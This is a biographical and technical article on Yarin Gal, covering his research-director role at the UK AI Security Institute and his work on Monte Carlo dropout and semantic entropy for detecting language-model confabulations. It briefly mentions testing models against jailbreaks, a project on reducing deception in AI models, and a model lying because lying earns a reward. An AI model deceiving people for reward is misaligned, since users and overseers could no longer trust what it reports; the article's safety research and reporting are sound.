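# Yarin Gal: research director at the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Security Institute, and researcher on uncertainty in AI

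## Gal's post in government and how it changed

Yarin Gal is professor of machine learning at the University of Oxford, where he leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML). In September 2023 he became the first research director of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government had set up that year to look for dangers in advanced AI. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute two months later and changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (both are abbreviated AISI). Gal kept his Oxford post while working there, and by July 2026 he had moved from research director to adviser.

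Gal did his doctorate under Zoubin Ghahramani in the Cambridge machine learning group, according to OATML's *Yarin Gal*, and held a research fellowship at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, before moving to Oxford. His early work was in Bayesian deep learning, which provides methods for quantifying the uncertainty in a neural network's output. His Oxford group, OATML, had dealt with the government before 2023. In 2021, two of his doctoral students presented their joint research on mask-wearing and Covid-19 to the Cabinet Office and advised it on mask policy, according to OATML's *News*.

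Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions or write computer code. Its weights are the many numbers, adjusted during training, that store what it has learned. Many developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers use the model through a website. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download and alter the weights, and cannot recall them afterwards.

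An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A safeguard is a technical measure to stop people from using a model to cause harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests.

### Why the government wanted its own researchers

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised ministers. The foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, likens the release to a "Sputnik moment for humanity". In May 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak got each of them to agree to let officials test new models before release.

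The department could make little use of that promise because it had almost nobody who could run the tests. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), he wrote that the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused a doctorate to take the job. Hogarth wanted to hire more researchers so that testing would be independent of the companies. He argued that more capable models might help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, that somebody had to test for this, and that unless a neutral third party developed the tests, the companies would be "marking their own homework".

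Hogarth measured progress by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three to more than fifty in eleven weeks. The second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), from the end of October, put it at 150. This is an odd measure, since one senior recruit can add a decade and it doesn't show whether the team's tests are any good. But recruitment was the bottleneck. Hogarth said the Taskforce's hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join, and he acknowledged that government could not compete with industry on pay. Letting professors keep their university posts makes it easier for them to accept a government role, though Hogarth did not give that as the reason for Gal's terms.

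### The appointment

The first progress report, published on 7 September 2023, announced that Gal would join from Oxford as research director and remain an associate professor there. Hogarth described Gal as "a globally recognised leader in Machine Learning" but did not list the duties of the post. Christ Church, Gal's Oxford college, added in *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* that Gal was the team's first research director. OATML's announcement two weeks later called the post "Director of Research", which seems to be a loose version of the same title.

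The same announcement included a smaller role for David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). He was to work with the Taskforce while it planned its research for the AI Safety Summit, the meeting of governments and companies at Bletchley Park that November. He returned to academic work and advocacy after about six months.

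At first, Gal and the other leaders had fairly separate jobs. Gal led the research. Hogarth, as chair, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary. Ollie Ilott, who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office in Downing Street, became director and ran the civil service team. Jade Leung joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI. By May 2024 she had become the institute's chief technology officer.

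### From Taskforce to institute

The Taskforce kept its new name for only eight weeks. Sunak announced in late October 2023 that its work would continue in an AI Safety Institute, and launched the institute on 2 November, at the end of the summit. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, presented this as putting the Taskforce "on a permanent footing". Only part of the Taskforce's mission moved to the institute, the part closest to Gal's field. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening the country's AI capabilities.

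A Labour government made the second change of name, which Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that "Security" better fitted the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Research on safeguards against misuse fits either name.

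Gal kept the same title through all this, but the post changed. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced two more research directors in the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*: Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who would lead the work on AI's effects on society. In May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) still listed all three as research directors. Irving was chief scientist by January 2025, when TIME interviewed him.

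Irving's *Why I joined AISI* gives some idea of how the scientific work was split. He writes that he started in April 2024, when most of the technical work was testing models for worrying capabilities and testing how well their safeguards held. He asked what else there was to do if evaluations were already being handled, and filled a whiteboard with other topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, particularly those about loss of human control over AI. He also advised on evaluations and diplomacy.

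The fullest public description of a research director's job is the AI Security Institute's advertisement *Research Director* (August 2025). The successful candidate would direct one of three technical teams (Safeguards, Cyber and Autonomous Systems, or Control) or propose a new one. They would set that team's direction, develop its younger researchers, deal with AI companies and allied governments, and work with Irving and Leung on strategy for a technical staff of 100. The job is senior, but narrower than being the sole research director of a team still hiring its first scientists. The advertisement describes a new hire's duties, and Gal's own may have differed.

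### The Safeguards team and work with universities

OATML's biography of Gal says he founded the Safeguards team while research director at the Taskforce, which, if the name is taken strictly, would mean the autumn of 2023. By February 2024 Hogarth was listing safeguards as one of four areas of testing, alongside misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems, and was advertising for someone to lead a team on "Safeguards Analysis". The team's task was to test how well a model's protections withstand people's attempts to get round them. Those attempts are often called jailbreaks, and the organised search for them red teaming.

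AISI also set up an Academic Engagement Programme for researchers outside government. The AI Safety Institute's page *Academic Engagement* does not name a founder, so Gal's role in the programme is hard to judge. The institute wanted collaborators on safeguards, safety cases and the science of evaluations, subjects close to his own work.

Academics could apply at any time with a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word project proposal. AISI staff would then work out the project with them, which usually lasted four to six months. Participants could work with the institute's researchers, and their results might inform its tests of real models and its policy advice. AISI could provide funding or computing power case by case. The results were to be made public as joint papers, code, datasets or competitions. Early examples included a project with Sergey Levine at Berkeley on reducing deception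 in AI models and one with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon on unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model after training. A third, with Oxford, was a survey of unlearning, probably *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, which lists Gal as its last author.

The other half of the programme was a series of workshops, the first at the hacker conference DEF CON. AISI used them to compile a "problem book" of open research questions about the security of generative AI, including malicious use of models, whether or not their weights are public.

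### When the title changed

Gal was still "a Research Director" at AISI in 2025, according to Christ Church's *Professor Gal and colleagues make major advance in open-source AI safety*. The AI Security Institute's staff page, *Yarin Gal*, gave the same title in May 2026, but it may be out of date, since it still carried a banner announcing the institute's new name more than a year after the renaming. In June 2026, the list of leaders in the institute's *About* included Irving as chief scientist and Summerfield as research director, but not Gal.

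By July 2026, OATML was describing Gal as "Expert Advisor to AISI" and "formerly a Research Director". By 23 November, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page was quoting him as "Former Research Director". Neither the date of the change nor the reason for it is public. From the available evidence, it could have happened at any time between the Christ Church article in 2025 and July 2026.

Many of the first leaders changed jobs within about a year, so there is no good reason to attach special significance to Gal's move. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott as head of AISI, as the news site Transformer revealed in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Ilott took charge of a new "AI Taskforce" in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, which is a different body from the one Gal joined (Civil Service World,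 *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By November AISI was also listing Irving as a former chief scientist.

### Two posts at once

The clearest benefit of Gal's double position was that researchers could work across both AISI and Oxford. Xander Davies leads AISI's red-teaming group and is Gal's doctoral student at Oxford, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Davies can attack frontier models' safeguards for the government and publish on the same problems as an academic. Gal's publication list includes several papers with AISI staff, such as the study of open-weight models by Oxford, AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI that Christ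 Church reported in 2025. Gal might have found it harder to keep up these collaborations as a full-time official, and would have lacked AISI's access to unreleased models as a full-time academic.

Holding both posts carries the usual risks of working for two employers. AISI could give outside researchers money and computing power, and anyone who runs a university lab has an interest in where such support goes. A supervisor who is also senior at a student's workplace has authority over that student in both places. Industry work could create further conflicts. OATML's biography of Gal lists advisory work for the Japanese robotics company Preferred Networks and for "numerous startups", but gives no dates, so it is unclear whether any of it overlapped with the government post. The two jobs could also compete for Gal's time. The 2025 advertisement specified at least three days a week in the London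 office, though it left room for secondments. Gal's own hours are not public.

Hogarth wrote in a closing note to his first report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. People leaving would come under the business appointment rules, which govern the jobs that officials take after government. He did not explain how this applied to someone who stayed on a university's payroll. That does not show that a conflict arose. It is also a milder problem than the one the Taskforce existed to solve, since an Oxford professor does not profit when a particular company's model passes its tests.

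### What AISI could not do

The institute where Gal worked could not compel companies to give it access to their models, so it negotiated voluntary access. TIME reported that the government first asked for the models' weights, that the companies refused, and that officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. The two sides settled on testing through the companies' own servers. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, the testers would ask about a harmless one that required the same skills.

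A good result could not prove a model safe either. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* (November 2024) that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorsed a model as safe. AISI also held back some results because they contained sensitive material, which makes its work hard for outsiders to check. The trade association techUK (2024) pointed out that developers still decided whether to release a model. Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they hoped would give it more power and independence.

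## Measuring what a neural network does not know

Much of Gal's research before his government post dealt with the practical problem of telling when a neural network's output is little better than a guess. His best-known method repurposes dropout, a technique already used to train many networks.

### Why a high probability can mean little

An ordinary classifier ends with the softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani argued that these numbers should not be read as the chance that each answer is right. Training fits a function to the examples in the dataset, and nothing constrains that function elsewhere. Suppose the score separating two classes is 2 at the edge of the training data, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.88. If the score keeps rising in a straight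 line, an input ten times as far out gets a score of 20 and a probability within about two billionths of 1, even though the network has had no training on anything like it.

Ordinary training finds a single value for each weight, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights. This distribution starts as a prior, chosen before seeing any data. The data then update it to a posterior, which gives more probability to settings of the weights that explain the examples well. The network's prediction is an average over all possible settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Near the training data, plausible settings mostly give similar predictions because they fit the same examples. Far from the data, their predictions can differ, which moves the average probability away from 0 or 1.

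Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a network of any useful size. Approximations existed before 2015, but Gal and Ghahramani complained that the leading ones doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off random units during training, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off when they use the finished network. Gal and Ghahramani left it on:

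1. Train the network in the usual way, with dropout before every layer of weights.
2. At prediction time, keep switching off units at random, with a fresh random choice on each run.
3. Pass the same input through the network T times.
4. Take the mean of the T outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. If the output is a quantity such as a temperature, add a constant to the variance for noise in the measurements.

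Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of methods for two-class problems, used 200 passes, and using 50 or 500 instead made no significant difference. The passes can run in parallel.

The justification comes from variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is too hard to compute. It searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the true distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gal and Ghahramani used a family of distributions over weight matrices whose columns are randomly set to zero. Setting a column to zero has the same effect as switching off a unit.

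The search balances how well the randomly thinned networks fit the data against how far the distribution is from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani estimated the fit with one random thinning per training example, and approximated the distance from the prior with a penalty on large weights. The resulting objective is the same one engineers already minimise when they train with dropout and a weight penalty, so anyone with a network trained this way can get uncertainty estimates from it without retraining.

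The method approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability model over functions. It uses a finite network in place of that process, the dropout family in place of its posterior, and T passes in place of the full average. How well the spread measures uncertainty depends on how good these approximations are.

One of their tests used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. For a point far beyond the data, the ordinary dropout network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted badly, but with a wide spread. The spread stopped growing with distance from the data when the network used a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output). On each of ten standard regression datasets, Monte Carlo dropout scored better than two specialised methods on log-likelihood,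 which depends on both the prediction and the size of its error bars.

### Separating ignorance from noise

A wide spread of possible answers can have two causes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. A classifier for handwritten digits has epistemic uncertainty about a style of 7 missing from its training set, and aleatoric uncertainty about a scrawl that even the writer might read as a 1 or a 7. In the *Deep Insights* chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Gal adds that a more precise sensor can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so the boundary between the two kinds depends partly on what one treats as fixed.

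Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. It is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.056.

With Monte Carlo dropout there are two entropies to compute. One averages the T predictions first and then takes the entropy of the result, which gives the total uncertainty. The other takes the entropy of each pass separately and then averages, which gives the uncertainty that remains even when the weights are fixed. The difference between them is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights:

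mutual information = entropy of the mean prediction − mean entropy of the passes

This is the amount that the true label would be expected to reveal about the weights, and it serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Here are two inputs that look identical if one sees only the mean:

| | Probability of class 1 in each pass | Mean probability | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
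|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.5 every time | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Input B | 0.99 in half, 0.01 in half | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | about 0.64 |

For input A, every version of the network gives even odds, so by this measure another label would add no information. For input B, the versions are nearly certain but give conflicting predictions. A label would show which versions are wrong, so more data would help with B.

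### Choosing which data to label

Labels are expensive when they come from experts such as dermatologists. In active learning, a program repeatedly picks examples for an expert to label, then trains on them. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, used Monte Carlo dropout to pick the examples. They started with 20 labelled images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added the ten highest-scoring images in each round.

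Choosing images by mutual information brought the error on MNIST down to 5% after 335 added images, compared with 835 for random choice. Total entropy took about the same number, 355, and the variation ratio, which is one minus the highest mean probability, took only 295. Separating ignorance from noise, as mutual information does, may have gained so little because MNIST digits are mostly clear.

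The separation mattered more for skin cancer. The dataset had 900 images of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant, and the program chose 100 at a time. The variation ratio failed because it gave every candidate the same score. Selecting images by mutual information turned up more malignant ones than random choice did, and the classifier improved faster. After four rounds it did better than a classifier trained on all the available images, perhaps because this selection avoided near-identical images with conflicting labels. The evidence is thin, though, because each test set held only 200 images and results varied widely between the two splits of the data.

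Other Bayesian neural networks allow the same split. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) applies it to networks with extra random inputs that represent complicated noise, and uses it to find informative examples.

### Does the spread measure ignorance?

This works only if the passes disagree where data are scarce and come to agree as data accumulate. Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, objected in 2016 that dropout does not ensure this. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gave a short proof. Suppose that every observation in a dataset appears a thousand times instead of once. The average error and the penalty on large weights stay the same for any given weights, so training arrives at the same network. With a fixed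 dropout rate, the spread of the passes also stays the same, whereas a proper posterior would have become much narrower.

Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and it assumes a fixed penalty, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty weakens as the dataset grows. The weaker penalty doesn't help much, because it allows larger weights, which tend to widen the spread at a fixed dropout rate. The flaw is most serious for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it could keep exploring an option it has already tried thousands of times.

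Gal had by then conceded the main point. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) described the fixed rate as a "degeneracy", because the network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and then it no longer fits the data. They proposed learning the dropout rate during training. The variational objective contains a term that pushes the rate towards 0.5, and this term loses influence as the dataset grows. Ordinary training methods cannot adjust the rate when each unit is either kept or dropped, so they replaced this binary choice with a continuous value that is usually very close to 0 or 1.

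They tried this on points scattered around a straight line, with noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimate of the noise approached 1. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Gal's thesis also includes a proof that, for linear regression with unlimited data, the best dropout rate is zero and the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point.

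The thesis's results for deep networks are less reassuring. In one setting the variational objective favoured a dropout rate of 0.5 over no dropout, yet the network without dropout did better on test data. Gal called such results "perplexing" and offered four possible explanations. Osband and colleagues accepted that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation, but pointed out that this does not guarantee how quickly the error shrinks or how close the answer is to exact Bayesian inference.

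A more basic criticism came from medical imaging, where Monte Carlo dropout had become popular. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) concluded that it is not. They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function. Dropout can keep or remove each weight, which makes 1,024 possible versions of the model, and none of them matched the true function. The method therefore gave that function zero probability, unlike the standard Gaussian approximations.

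That test is severe because any finite collection of models, including an ensemble of separately trained networks, would almost certainly fail it. A user who wants error bars may not care whether the collection contains the exact weights. Their other complaint is stronger. All 1,024 versions come from one trained network with some weights set to zero, so their disagreement reflects the design of dropout and need not match the range of models that the data allow. Users also commonly choose the dropout rate to maximise accuracy, which may not give the posterior the right width.

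Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout changes the Bayesian model itself by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero. Gal had explored a similar idea in his thesis, where he derived a close relative of dropout from such a prior and raised the possibility that the dropout rate is part of the model rather than the approximation. On that reading, the method can still count as approximate inference, but for a different model from the one the user started with, and Le Folgoc and colleagues consider even that approximation naive. The spread in predictions seems to be a useful warning signal that needs checking on each new task.

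### Where these methods stand

Monte Carlo dropout remains in use because it is easy to add and takes little computation. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) applies it to light from astronomical objects. The paper uses a dropout rate of 12.5% because that gave the highest accuracy of the rates tried, a way of choosing that Le Folgoc and colleagues had criticised. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the variance across passes to measure epistemic uncertainty. Researchers also continue to modify the method, as in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026).

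The doubts persist, as the title of *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) shows. Gal's group has been working on alternatives that need only one pass through the network. A Bayesian last layer treats only the final layer of weights as uncertain. This reduces the problem to a form of linear regression, but it understates epistemic uncertainty because the earlier weights are uncertain too. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026), which Gal co-wrote, restores some of the missing uncertainty.

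Their method measures how much the output would change if each weight before the last layer changed slightly. Using all of these sensitivities directly would take far too much computation, so the method finds the linear formula that best predicts them from the signals entering the last layer, and uses it to adjust that layer's calculation. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved that, when the method uses all the training data, its uncertainty is never smaller than that of a standard Bayesian last layer. The proof does not show that the larger figure is correct, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

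In one of these, a network trained on data about red wine had to recognise white wine as unfamiliar. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen white wine gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen red one. It rose from 0.88 with the standard last layer to 0.96. Using only part of the training data for the uncertainty calculation made almost no difference.

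The new method had mixed results against plain dropout. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, dropout's probabilities were off by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.9 for the new method. Dropout was also marginally better at recognizing pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar (0.92 against 0.91). The new method did better on the harder task of recognizing photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, as unfamiliar, but scored only 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Dropout needs repeated passes, which take more computation as the network gets larger.

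## Detecting made-up answers with semantic entropy

Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times and measures how much the outputs disagree. A language model's answers to the same question can change from one run to the next without dropout, because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) in turn from a probability distribution. Disagreement between the answers suggests uncertainty, but only if they differ in meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are worded differently but give the same answer. Semantic entropy is therefore computed over the meanings of the sampled answers rather than their wording.

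Lorenz Kuhn, Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in "Semantic Uncertainty", a 2023 conference paper. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published the better-known version, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in Nature in June 2024. They changed the calculation, extended it to longer texts and tested it on newer models. In a blog post with the same title, OATML adds that bugs in the 2023 code had made the earlier results look much worse than they should have.

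### Confabulations and other errors

People use "hallucination" for almost any false statement by a language model. Farquhar and colleagues deal with one kind, confabulation, in which an answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices). In their example, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D.

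A model can also repeat a misconception from its training data, lie because lying earns a reward, or make the same reasoning mistake every time. These errors may look just like confabulations to a reader, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that they have different causes and need different remedies. Asking the question again will not reveal them if the answer stays the same.

### How the calculation works

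One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers have the same meaning, for this method, if each entails the other in the context of the question. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. The main experiments used ten, at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is).
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
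3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy of the result, where P(c) is the probability of group c:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which makes it very small for long answers. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities. They say this step has little theoretical justification but works in practice. For most of the experiments, they used GPT-3.5 to determine which answers entailed each other.

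Some companies do not reveal token probabilities. A discrete variant of the method therefore sets P(c) to the share of sampled answers that fall in group c, which requires only the text. It performed about as well. Here it is applied to three sets of ten answers, next to a naive entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer:

| Ten sampled answers | Naive entropy (nats) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
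|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings of one meaning | 2.30 | 0 |
| Ten wordings, with meanings split 6, 3 and 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0 | 0 |

The 0.90 comes from −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1). Naive entropy does not distinguish the first two cases, although the model is consistent in only one of them. Neither measure detects the error in the third.

Longer texts need more preparation, because a model that writes a biography twice may cover different facts in a different order, and these differences are little help in judging whether a particular fact is right. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split the text into separate claims and, for each claim, write six questions it could answer. The original model then answered each question three times. They computed the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averaged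 it over the six questions. Most of the procedure's errors came from the question-writing step, because some questions missed obvious aspects of the claim.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues used five sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary maths problems). They took 400 test questions from each and withheld any accompanying passages, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Six versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered the questions, giving 30 combinations of model and question set. Each model also gave one answer at low temperature, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer.

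The main measure was again AUROC, this time for ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones.

| Method | How it scores an answer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its answer beside alternatives and reads off the probability it gives to "True" | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over the answers without grouping | 0.691 |
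| Embedding regression | A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes, so it ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round. Part of the shortfall arises because the test counted every kind of error, not only confabulations, and Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a lower bound. They conclude that confabulations are a main category of error because semantic entropy beat a classifier that can in principle spot other kinds too. This evidence is indirect, since they did not sort the errors by cause.

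To test the method on longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They checked 150 claims by hand and found 45 of them false. Discrete semantic entropy picked out the false claims better than an adapted P(True), and better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only after the most doubtful 20% of claims were removed. In this small sample, GPT-4's repeated answers contained information about its likely errors that was missing from its direct judgments of the claims.

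### Limits and the replies to them

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not detect answers that are consistently wrong. OATML suggests that a user who sees a low score can be "moderately confident" that the answer is not a careless error, but warns against relying on the score for more than that.

Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Naive entropy got this case right. In another case, the method treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. The researchers say the right grouping depends on context, and OATML recommends that users check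 examples from their own use before relying on the method.

Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the order of the answers can also affect the entropy. Suppose that answer B matches both A and C, but A and C do not match each other. If B comes first, all three form one group and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, C gets its own group and the entropy is 0.64. They propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

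Semantic entropy also does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. An ambiguous question with several correct answers can therefore get a high score even if the model has all the relevant information.

The last limit is that sampling and comparing answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, according to OATML. But according to the blog post, five samples are plenty, the extra computation costs pennies per query, and asking a model to reason step by step often takes about as much computation.

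### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Gal's group soon found an approximation that needs less computation. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, or probes, on a model's hidden states, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. For each training question, they recorded the hidden state from one answer and used ten more sampled answers to label the question as having high or low semantic entropy. The probe learned to predict that label, so nobody had to mark which answers were true. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer and adds almost no computation. A version that uses the hidden state at the end of the question can give a score before the model has written anything.

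The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. To check that the probes were not relying on some accidental feature, Kossen and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 7B passages containing the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on such passages.

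On familiar question sets, the probes did about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, and on new sets they did better by 0.02 to 0.10 in AUROC, depending on the model. They did worse than full sampling. They also need access to the model's hidden states, so someone who can see only its text has to use the discrete variant and generate the samples.

### A test on medical questions

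In August 2025 Gal, Kossen and Oxford specialists in women's health published a test of the method. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, by Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, used questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o, the model tested, is unlikely to have been trained on them. The team removed questions that needed images or tables or did not suit short answers, which left 1,670. GPT-4o answered each one ten times.

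The model got about half of the questions right. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable an answer's tokens are. Three specialists then checked 105 questions by hand, and with their judgements the AUROC was 0.97 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for perplexity. They found the grouping of answers fully correct for only 30% of questions, by a strict standard that required every group to have a single meaning that no other group shared.

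The 0.97 needs some caution because the specialists saw the answers already sorted into groups when they judged them, and the sample was small. The automatic scoring, which the preprint *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes in detail, is also a problem because it counted the answer as wrong if two or more groups tied for largest. Ten answers with ten different meanings therefore counted as an error automatically, and they also have the highest possible semantic entropy, so the rule creates some of the correlation that the study set out to measure. Somewhat reassuringly, other definitions of a correct answer did not significantly change the AUROC.

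When all ten answers fell into one group, the result that the method rated safest, the specialists marked 90% of the answers correct.

### Confident errors in newer models

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues showed that a model can make such errors even when it knows the answer. They selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again with a different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then got some of them wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy was one of the three measures of certainty they used.

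The same questions tended to produce confident errors under two quite different introductions, which suggests that these errors were not just noise from an imperfect threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 17% when semantic entropy was the measure, compared with 3% for randomly chosen errors. The percentages cover only questions that the model could answer, so they do not show the share of confident errors in ordinary use.

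In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak and colleagues questioned how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many use ROUGE, a score for how many words an answer shares with the reference, which penalises correct answers for being long. Janiak and colleagues instead used a language model as judge, which agreed much better with people. In one test, perplexity's AUROC then fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which the paper gives as a 45.9% drop, measured relative to the lower figure. Semantic entropy did better, averaging 0.760 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.712 on Mistral 7B, the best of the six methods when the prompt contained no examples. The criticism hardly applies to the main results in *Nature*, because GPT-4 had judged those answers.

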